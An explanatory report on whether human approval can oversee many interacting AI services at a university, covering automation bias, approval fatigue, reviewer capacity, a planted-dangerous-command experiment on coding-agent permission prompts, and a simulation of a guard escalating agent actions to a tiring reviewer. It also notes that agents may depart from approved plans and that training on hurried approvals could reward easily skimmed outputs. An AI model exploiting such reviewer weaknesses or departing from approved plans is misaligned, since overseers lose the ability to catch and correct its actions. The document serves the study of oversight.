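# Can one institution's human oversight cope with many interacting AI services?

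## What does it mean for people to approve the work of a university's AI services?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what AI systems produce, judge it, and step in when it is wrong. Universities now use AI in admissions, grading, student support and research, and they rely heavily on human oversight, usually promising for each use that a person approves whatever matters. This promise is harder to picture for a dozen tools, some of which use what others have produced, than for one tool with one reviewer.

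The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight more exactly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). At least one human operator must monitor a system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene if necessary. This oversight counts as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, so a reviewer who approves everything and improves nothing does not provide effective oversight.

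An AI service is any AI tool an institution runs for a task. A mid-sized university might run five. An essay scorer rates application essays, as one does at Virginia Tech. A grading service drafts marks and written feedback. A chatbot answers students' questions about fees, deadlines and housing. A prediction model flags students at risk of failing or dropping out, and another service checks grant applications for the research office. In *Pluralistic idealism alone won't govern the future*, Sackley (2026) lists admissions triage, assessment, student support and research administration among the areas where universities already deploy AI, and notes that these areas also generate the most complaints and appeals.

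### Tools that suggest and agents that act

The essay scorer only produces a number, which somebody then has to read and act on. An agent is an AI service that plans, acts through software and adjusts to the result over several steps. *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. A perception module takes in text or data, a memory holds the current task and older knowledge, and a reasoning module picks the next step. An action module carries out that step, perhaps by sending a message or calling another program, and a feedback loop checks whether it worked. If the university's chatbot had those parts, a student's question about dropping chemistry could end in a changed registration record instead of a paragraph of advice.

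An approval gate is the point where an AI service must wait until a person accepts or rejects its output or action. A tool that only suggests has a gate of sorts, since a bad suggestion does harm only when someone follows it. Without a gate, an agent's bad action has already happened by the time anyone looks, so somebody has to build one and decide which actions trigger it.

In practice the line is less clear. The University of Kent's learning-technology post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a system described as mere "support" may determine which information staff see or which cases get attention first. EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary in England began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score. EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations,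 the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. By that standard, a university would have to check how often its readers depart from its essay scorer's results, even if its policy calls the scorer "advisory".

### Four forms of oversight

"A person approves it" can describe at least four arrangements, which differ in how much of the work a person sees before it takes effect.

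In the strictest form of approval, a person approves every item. The lecturer opens each draft grade, reads the student's work and the proposed feedback, and then releases the grade or overrides it, which means rejecting or changing what the AI proposed. This is commonly called human-in-the-loop, and *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends it for systems of medium or high risk. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position on automated decisions, which are subject to their own legal duties. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if someone reviews each decision before the organisation applies it to a person. Occasional spot-checks are not enough because they let some decisions through unchecked.

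A university can instead have people approve only escalated items, which are cases an AI service sends to a person for a decision. The chatbot answers questions about library hours by itself and passes a fee dispute to an adviser. This saves a great deal of labour, but oversight then depends on the services escalating the right cases. EDPS lists the belief that automated systems will hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions about oversight, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody gave it a way to defer. If the chatbot wrongly keeps a case, the adviser never sees it and cannot correct the mistake.

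The word "approver" can mislead a university that is buying AI services. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the role more narrowly, saying that the approver is needed only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. So a supplier who offers a product with "the user as approver" may mean that it will refer only some cases to a person, while the dean who buys it expects somebody to read every item.

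A third possibility, often called human-on-the-loop, is for a person to watch the system and intervene when necessary. Suppose the at-risk model automatically sends reminders to flagged students, without anyone approving each message. A student-success manager follows the totals on a dashboard, opens some of the logs, and can switch the service off. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve this arrangement for low-risk systems. It does little good unless the person watching has the authority to stop the service. Sackley imagines an admissions triage system that starts systematically downgrading applicants from certain departments. Complaints rise, but responsibility is split between admissions, IT, the lawyers and the supplier. None of them can halt the system mid-cycle, and the admissions round ends before the review does.

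Finally, people can approve a service once, before use. A committee reviews the grant-checking service's test results and data handling and signs it off, after which nobody has to look at individual outputs. EDPS regards oversight of a running system as potentially more consequential than a prior check, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. According to ICO, designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes.

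In practice, a university will mix all four, and it should. The University of Kent suggests choosing among them by asking what happens if the system makes a mistake, how easy the mistake would be to spot and correct, and who suffers if nobody does. A wrong answer about library hours briefly inconveniences one student, while a wrong grade can lose a student a scholarship, and the student may never learn that software proposed the grade.

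### What a reviewer needs

In the Kent post's worked example, an AI system reads a student's message to the support office, assigns it a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests which team should take it. A member of staff sees a summary and chooses to approve, edit or refer. This is a human decision point on a workflow diagram, but whether it works as one depends on the reviewer's time, information, competence and authority to refuse.

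Poland's public employment service lacked most of these, and its human supervision was close to nominal even though every decision had a supervisor. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers could formally override the result, but according to EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to check against the individual case.

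Time is the easiest of the four to specify. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and cool-down periods for people who handle high-stakes or distressing decisions. Few universities provide these conditions during marking season.

More explanation does not always help people judge a proposal, because a clear rationale can make a bad one more persuasive. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short vignettes, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. For draft grades, this is a reason to show the lecturer the student's own work before the paragraph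 that justifies the mark.

A competent reviewer must be able to mark the essay and know where the grading service tends to go wrong. The EDPS checklist includes training on known failures and periodic tests in which staff decide without the system's help. These tests deserve more attention than they usually get, because a lecturer who has only ever edited AI drafts may have no independent standard for judging them.

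Reviewers also need the authority to change or stop what a system does. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Formal authority can also fail in practice. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were responsible for validating the debt notices, but management's targets rewarded volume and many notices went out without proper review. EDPS therefore adds the condition that reviewers must be trying to reduce the risk and the institution must want them to. Its checklist calls for a right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Kent's post points out that a workflow pushes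 staff towards approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification.

Even a well-equipped reviewer cannot make up for a poor service. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should not go into production until its makers have fixed it.

### How far adoption and governance have come

The *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), from the trade publication Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research, collected answers from 130 officers on American campuses between March 13 and April 14. About 39% said their institution relied significantly more on AI than a year before. Only 31% reported strong data governance for AI, and 28% thought their institution was handling AI adeptly.

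The invitation went to 2,379 people, 6% responded, and the margin of error is 8 percentage points. In 2025, 32% reported greater reliance and 35% reported adept handling. Both shares have moved by seven points, which is too little to establish a trend. The margin covers only sampling error, and doesn't correct for the possibility that officers with strong feelings about AI were more likely to reply.

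The survey still gives a rough idea of where universities use AI. About half of the officers (49%) said their institution uses chatbots or virtual assistants. Smaller shares reported AI in research and data analysis (37%), admissions (28%), predicting student performance (21%), advising and support (19%), and grading (12%). More than half (54%) said their institution was still piloting isolated projects, so the university with five services in full operation is ahead of most. About a quarter (24%) described fragmented approaches to governance, and another 19% reported no formal process.

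When asked about student safety, 47% of respondents said they assess AI tools for potential harm before release, while 21% said they review the tools' safety regularly. Approval before use seems to be about twice as common as regular review afterward.

Staff have taken up AI tools faster than their institutions have set policies for them. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed 1,960 people working in the sector in autumn 2025, most of them in the United States. In its report, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, 94% of respondents had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but only 54% were aware of any policy or guideline on such use. Poor communication probably does not fully explain this, because 38% of executive leaders, who are among the people who would write a policy, were also unaware of one. A university can put approval gates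 on the services it runs but not on a chatbot that a lecturer opens in a browser, and 56% of respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide.

### The case for approval

Supporters value approval first because it makes a person responsible for the decision. A dean cannot ask a model to account for itself, but can require the lecturer who signed the grade to explain it. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that AI often lacks an understanding of human values and experience, and that in high-stakes fields it should inform professional judgement while people make the decision. Approval also gives students someone to appeal to. Sackley, who is otherwise scathing about governance by committee, judges oversight of an academic integrity system by whether a student it flags can challenge the decision quickly and "reach a human with authority" before the consequences accumulate.

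Approval also suits decisions that are rare and serious, and it is difficult to think of a better arrangement for them. A university expels few students in a year, so it can give each case hours of attention, hear the student, and bring in a second reviewer, as EDPS's checklist proposes for disciplinary proceedings. With so few cases, the university can make sure reviewers have the time, information, competence and authority that are hard to guarantee in a busy queue.

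The argument from responsibility has critics. An opinion piece, The EDU Ledger's *Who, Me?* (2026), contends that AI lets institutions pass blame along a complex workflow, which dilutes accountability even when humans remain in the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić themselves relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures that began inside it. Both complaints describe a reviewer who could not realistically have decided otherwise, although in the first nobody is responsible and in the second the wrong person is. The supporters' argument is sound for a lecturer who reads each student's work, but it is weak when an adviser is rushing to clear a backlog.

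The promise of human approval may be hard to keep as the volume of work grows. Each new service adds items to a reviewer's queue, and the university does not hire reviewers as fast as it adds services. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 55% of officers already named skills and staff capacity among the main limits on AI's impact. Long queues may also cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention after approving many requests, most of them harmless.

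The other doubt is that an approval gate shows a person the output of one service, while mistakes can travel between services. Sudarshan and colleagues describe today's university systems as mostly fragmented and loosely connected, and they want to link them so that agents for learning, teaching and administration can coordinate across the institution. Every link is a handoff, in which one AI service passes data, text or a task to another. Suppose the chatbot logs a question about dropping chemistry as a wish to leave the university. The at-risk model takes in the log and raises the student's risk score, and an advising agent drafts an email about withdrawal. The adviser who approves the email sees a high score and a sensible draft, but not the question that the chatbot misread two handoffs earlier, where there was no approval gate.

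## What does repeated approval do to a reviewer's judgement?

Most of the evidence on repeated approval comes from outside universities. The closest parallel is programming, where an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

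### What a 93% approval rate can show

An approval rate depends on the requests a reviewer receives as well as on the reviewer's care. Rates this high may therefore not mean carelessness, though Anthropic suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". If 930 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer rejects the other 70 and approves 93%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, a poor reviewer who approves all ten but rejects 70 harmless ones they misunderstand also approves 93%.

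More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the share of bad requests that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

A university cannot work out *c* from the approval rate alone, because *b* and *f* are also unknown. It needs *c* to judge whether its reviewers are any use, and to measure *c*, somebody has to know which requests were bad.

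Hospitals have had this problem for years with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions but lets them override the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Where pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides, mostly against published guidelines, they judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate. So a doctor who dismisses nearly every alert may be careless, or the software may be giving too many unnecessary warnings.

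Anthropic has measured how often people reviewing Claude Code's permission prompts refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

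This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93%, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but not why more than four-fifths of the testers approved a dangerous command near the start, before they had much reason to be tired.

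### Automation bias

Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias can affect a reviewer even on the first case of the day.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half of them received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Roughly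 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group, and the trial didn't measure how either group would have done without advice. It does show that the physicians' accuracy followed the quality of the advice, despite their training and their freedom to ignore it.

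*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) does include unaided answers. With an AI model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if its answer lacked a supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. A citation also made them much more likely to accept correct advice (77% against 34%). An institution that measured only average accuracy would rightly call this a success, but the physicians had become less useful as a check on the model.

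The damage can also be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist became less accurate by adopting its error. This is a far better record than that of the Claude Code testers. It probably helped that the pathologists had the tissue in front of them and long training in reading it unaided.

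### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer one sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not require much trust in the machine. Suppose the grading service proposes 68 for an essay. The lecturer thinks this is too generous and lowers it to 64, but would have given 58 without seeing a draft mark. The university records this as an override, so anyone monitoring override rates will think the lecturer is resisting the software's influence, even though the draft mark raised the final mark by six points.

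Seeing the AI's view first does not necessarily leave people worse off overall. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better than those with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. This is reassuring for diagnosis, where good advice pulls a doctor towards the right answer, but less so for a reviewer who is meant to judge independently, because a second opinion is worth less when it starts from the same number as the first.

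### Loss of vigilance when errors are rare

A reviewer whose AI service is usually right spends most of the day approving correct work. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. They call this the low-prevalence effect.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had each participant search for a letter T among scattered Ls in 1,420 trials. A T was present in half of the trials for some participants and in a tenth for the rest. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Among the 60 people whose data the researchers kept, those with rare targets missed a larger share of them, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Participants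 reported their own mind wandering, and no one could check those reports.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more among untrained searchers in some experiments where targets appeared in 10% of trials or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

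Fewer errors get through when a service becomes more accurate, so a university is not better off with a less accurate one. In the baggage task, targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose only four-fold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags would have fallen to about a twelfth of its earlier level. But the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors that remain, so a university that justified the service by pointing to its reviewer is relying on a weaker safeguard than before.

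Long hours are a separate problem from rarity, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Under 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found. The experts' detection rate did not fall as they examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a break, and they raised fewer false alarms. The share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case. Cancers were rare throughout, so we can't tell from this study how many more the experts would have caught if cancers had been common. But the results are evidence against the idea that judgement must decline during a long session, at least for experts who set their own pace.

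False alarms wear people down in a different way. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. These went to 112 clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a care reminder for each additional reminder per appointment, and those who saw more repeated reminders for the same patient also accepted fewer care reminders.

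The same study also found that clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore alerts, and that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Fatigue alone does not easily explain these results. They are correlations, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Still, clutter and repetition seem to matter more than workload. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* supports this. It covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers, which appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024.

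### Loss of the skill needed to judge

The other three weaknesses affect people who know how to do the work. Over a longer period, a reviewer may stop knowing how.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what it is doing, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most. People keep a skill by using it, mostly on ordinary cases. Automation takes those cases away and leaves people with the rare failures, which are usually harder than the routine work was.

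A grading service could weaken a lecturer's judgement over several years. It handles conventional essays well, and the lecturer edits its drafts. Then a student submits an original, strange essay and the service marks it down. The lecturer has to recognise the essay's quality after a long time without marking from scratch.

### How developers supervise agents

Interviews with experienced software developers show several of these weaknesses in daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more.

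The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into instructions and planning beforehand and into reviewing the result, and they had found ways to shorten the review. Several judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd. They also tended to trust the agent in the areas they knew least about. One said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works" about a feature they had released in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

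Even simple corrections could be difficult. One developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent quite some time working out the agent's code. After each fix, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, which seems fair. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. But the developers were describing their own habits, and nobody checked how many errors each shortcut let through. The tasks were also mostly small, which made it easier to do without live monitoring, whereas Anthropic now promotes sessions in which an agent works for hours.

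### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies mainly on other people's studies, and some steps of the argument have much better support than others.

An agent's plans, tool calls and outputs arrive faster than a person can properly review them, and the reviewer is usually trying to get their own work done at the same time. Developers described this in interviews, so the evidence is about agents themselves.

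People under such a load take shortcuts and approve by habit. The interviews and Anthropic's experiment with the planted commands also support this. Mitchell and colleagues explain it with an older, more general psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, and that routine decisions favour the fast one.

The claim that prolonged use erodes skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues rely on Bainbridge, later automation research, and studies of people who use AI for other purposes. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it does not show that people who supervise agents become worse at finding errors. The interviews don't show this either, because the developer who did not know Go had never acquired that skill. A proper test would measure how well the same reviewers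 find errors before and after months of supervising an agent.

Developers of AI systems use people's approval as a sign of success in both training and evaluation. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken later reviews further. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop only as a possibility. A university could create a simple version of it by judging its AI suppliers on how rarely staff reject their drafts.

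They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent follows a plan of many steps and takes actions that the user must authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. These are reasons adaptation might be harder, but they don't show that it fails. Anthropic's experiment followed testers through single sessions, which is too short to show whether people adapt.

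A university doesn't need to wait for an answer about skill, because the first two steps alone make a signature on the hundredth draft of the day poor evidence that anyone judged it.

### Remedies, and whether they work

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. The closest to a deliberate pause is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. They also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. They want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, so that they keep the skill to review it.

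Experiments on visual search suggest that a ten-second delay on the "approve" button is unlikely to do much by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Forcing searchers to respond more slowly did not raise detection, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on whether the searcher was right, raised detection, and these also produced more false alarms.

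A pause looks more promising when it gives the reviewer information to weigh. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. The estimate is uncertain (the range is 1.4 to 13.9 points), and the ratings came from three other AI models, so the remedy is limited by how well those models work.

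Breaks are also among the proposals, but the mammography study gives reason for caution. After a break, experts recalled more women for further tests without finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the experts choose. A compulsory break every half hour could make a fluent marker less accurate, though an exhausted one needs rest.

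The case for rotation and for practice without AI rests on earlier research in other settings, and Mitchell and colleagues call for people to design and evaluate such measures for agents. Practice without AI is still easier to recommend, because it takes a lecturer a few hours a term and would show whether the lecturer's own marks had begun to drift towards the software's.

Asking reviewers for fewer and better decisions may help more than any of these. Anthropic found that users who reject only 3% of single permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap shows that people are still willing to refuse, but it does not prove that they scrutinise plans more closely. They may reject more plans because plans involve more matters of taste. A weakness of this approach, found in the developer interviews, is that an agent may depart from a plan that a person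 has carefully approved.

Too many requests can also lead people to remove the approval step. In the same post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. University staff who face a queue of harmless requests will look for a way to approve them in bulk, and a supplier will probably offer one.

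### How far these results apply to marking and admissions

If lecturers accept 93% of draft marks, the university learns very little from that figure until it knows how many of the drafts were wrong.

Among the experiments, the physician trials are the closest to academic work. A professional reads a written case, sees a suggested judgement with reasons, and decides. Admissions readers and markers do much the same, and there is no obvious reason why they would be immune to automation bias when doctors with 20 hours of training were not. The effect may differ in size at a university, however. The physicians received wrong advice in half of their cases, far more often than a university would knowingly accept from a service, and the cases were invented, so no real patient was at risk.

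The Claude Code figures are harder to apply to marking. A permission prompt interrupts other work and concerns one technical command, while reading an essay takes a lecturer many minutes and is the job itself. It would be a mistake to predict that lecturers will catch 13.6% of bad marks. Some university approvals do resemble permission prompts, and a university should expect the weakest review there. For example, an adviser who clears a long list of reminder emails or suggested replies makes a quick decision about a short text that is nearly always fine.

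Marks are also harder to verify than code or diagnoses. Code passes or fails its tests, and a diagnosis often turns out to be right or wrong, but two competent markers may reasonably give the same essay 58 and 64. Anchoring probably matters more in such work, because there is no definite answer to correct a misleading first number, and a mark that has drifted by six points does not look like a mistake.

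For the same reason, the encouraging results from mammography may not carry over well. The experts there did a single task they knew thoroughly, two of them examined each case independently, and missed cancers were often discovered later. In the study, 2,046 women had a cancer found through symptoms within three years of screening. By contrast, a student who receives a slightly low mark may never question it, and an applicant whom an essay scorer wrongly ranked near the bottom usually hears only that the university had many strong candidates.

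Some groups of staff are likely to lose more skill than others. A lecturer who teaches a seminar hears students reason every week, and so keeps some standard of comparison that does not depend on the grading service. A seasonal admissions reader may have less independent experience to draw on, especially one who started when the essay scorer was already running.

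## How many approvals can a fixed staff handle well?

Suppose a university's AI services send its reviewers 6,000 items a week, including draft marks, suggested replies and changes to student records. A careful review takes four minutes on average, so reviewing them all would take 400 hours a week. The university has ten reviewers who can each spend 20 hours a week on this work, for a total of 200 hours.

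The university can respond to the gap in four ways. Reviewers can spend two minutes on each item instead of four, or they can keep to four minutes and let the queue grow by 3,000 items a week, which leaves 30,000 waiting at the end of a ten-week term. The university can also hire ten more people or send its reviewers half as many items. If it has promised that a person will approve everything and has no money for hiring, only the first two options remain. Shorter reviews are much more likely, because nobody has to authorise them and they clear the queue every week.

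*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, cites research on patent examiners whose promotion left them less time for each application. They searched less for prior art and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Their work is similar to marking, since an expert reads a long document and judges it against a standard. Hurried reviewers of AI drafts may also approve more of them.

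According to the same paper, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. Capacity here means the number of cases a person can judge properly in a given period, which is 300 a week in the example. Training, tools and hiring can raise capacity, but only slowly, whereas a university can double a grading service's output in an afternoon by switching it on for a second faculty.

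Oversight saturation occurs when AI services produce more than their human reviewers can examine. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat it as a failure in its own right because it can last a long time before a mistake reveals it. They also point out that the volume of activity compounds as an organisation adds agents.

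### Why waits lengthen before the hours run out

Exactly 400 hours of staff time would not be enough, because items arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save idle time from a quiet day for a busy one.

The simplest textbook model of a queue has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, then:

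average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With four-minute reviews, an item waits an average of 4 minutes when a single reviewer is busy half the time, 16 minutes at 80%, 36 minutes at 90%, and more than six and a half hours at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% adds a tenth to the work but makes the wait eleven times as long. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing. Ten reviewers who share one queue do much better because each item goes to whoever is free, but their average wait still rises from under 3 minutes at 90% to nearly 40 at 99%.

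The same thing happens on a larger scale after a bad week. Suppose illness leaves 100 hours of unreviewed work and the staff have 200 hours a week. If ordinary work takes 180 of those hours, the reviewers clear the backlog in five weeks, but if it takes 196, they need 25 weeks. Universities should expect longer delays than the textbook model predicts, because essays and applications arrive in bunches around deadlines.

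*Queue & AI* (2026) models a person who decides which AI outputs are worth checking while other tasks wait. Every extra minute of checking delays those tasks, so the person sets a higher threshold for checking an output as the queue fills. Less checking then relieves the queue. This result is theoretical and nobody measured it in an office, but it suggests that waiting times are a poor warning sign, because a queue may hold steady when reviewers are checking fewer outputs.

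It makes sense for reviewers to be selective under pressure, but each one chooses which items to skip privately and at the busiest moment, without any decision by the university.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers also get worse as they work, sending them more cases could let more mistakes through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this by simulating a coding agent. A screening program, called a guard, gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to a person. Turan assembled 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, count as dangerous.

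The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability *r*, which depends on how many cases they have already seen:

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of cases reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity in cases. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, *r*_min, at 0.2. Each case beyond capacity therefore lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches that minimum.

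A reviewer with a capacity of 25 cases is still within capacity after 20, so the inner maximum is zero and *r* is 1. After 40 cases they are 15 over, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.70. After 80 cases they are 55 over, and the subtraction gives −0.10, so the floor applies and *r* is 0.2. *r* first reaches this floor at 65 cases and stays there.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it without asking, or because the guard escalated it and the reviewer missed it. Escalating more reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. For a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates 64% of all actions, and even then 42% of the dangerous ones do. When it escalates everything, 57% get through. Turan ran the simulation for two other capacities as well:

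| Reviewer capacity (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets 39% through, slightly less than the 42% for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who is sent work at the best possible rate. So the model supports hiring more reviewers about as strongly as it supports sending reviewers less to review.

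The order of cases also has a large effect. By Turan's formula, if all 83 dangerous actions came first, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let through little more than a third of them, even if every action were escalated, because the reviewer would see them while still fresh. Putting them first would require a guard that could reliably identify dangerous actions, which Turan's guard was far from able to do.

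Reviewer fatigue changes which policy is best. Turan also looked for the policy with the lowest penalty when the reviewer never errs. The penalty was 1 for a needless escalation, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. The best policy in that case was to escalate almost everything.

### How much weight the model can bear

Turan says plainly that the fatigue is an assumption. Assuming that reviewers get steadily worse after 25 cases guarantees the conclusion that they can be given too many, so the simulation cannot show that real reviewers behave this way.

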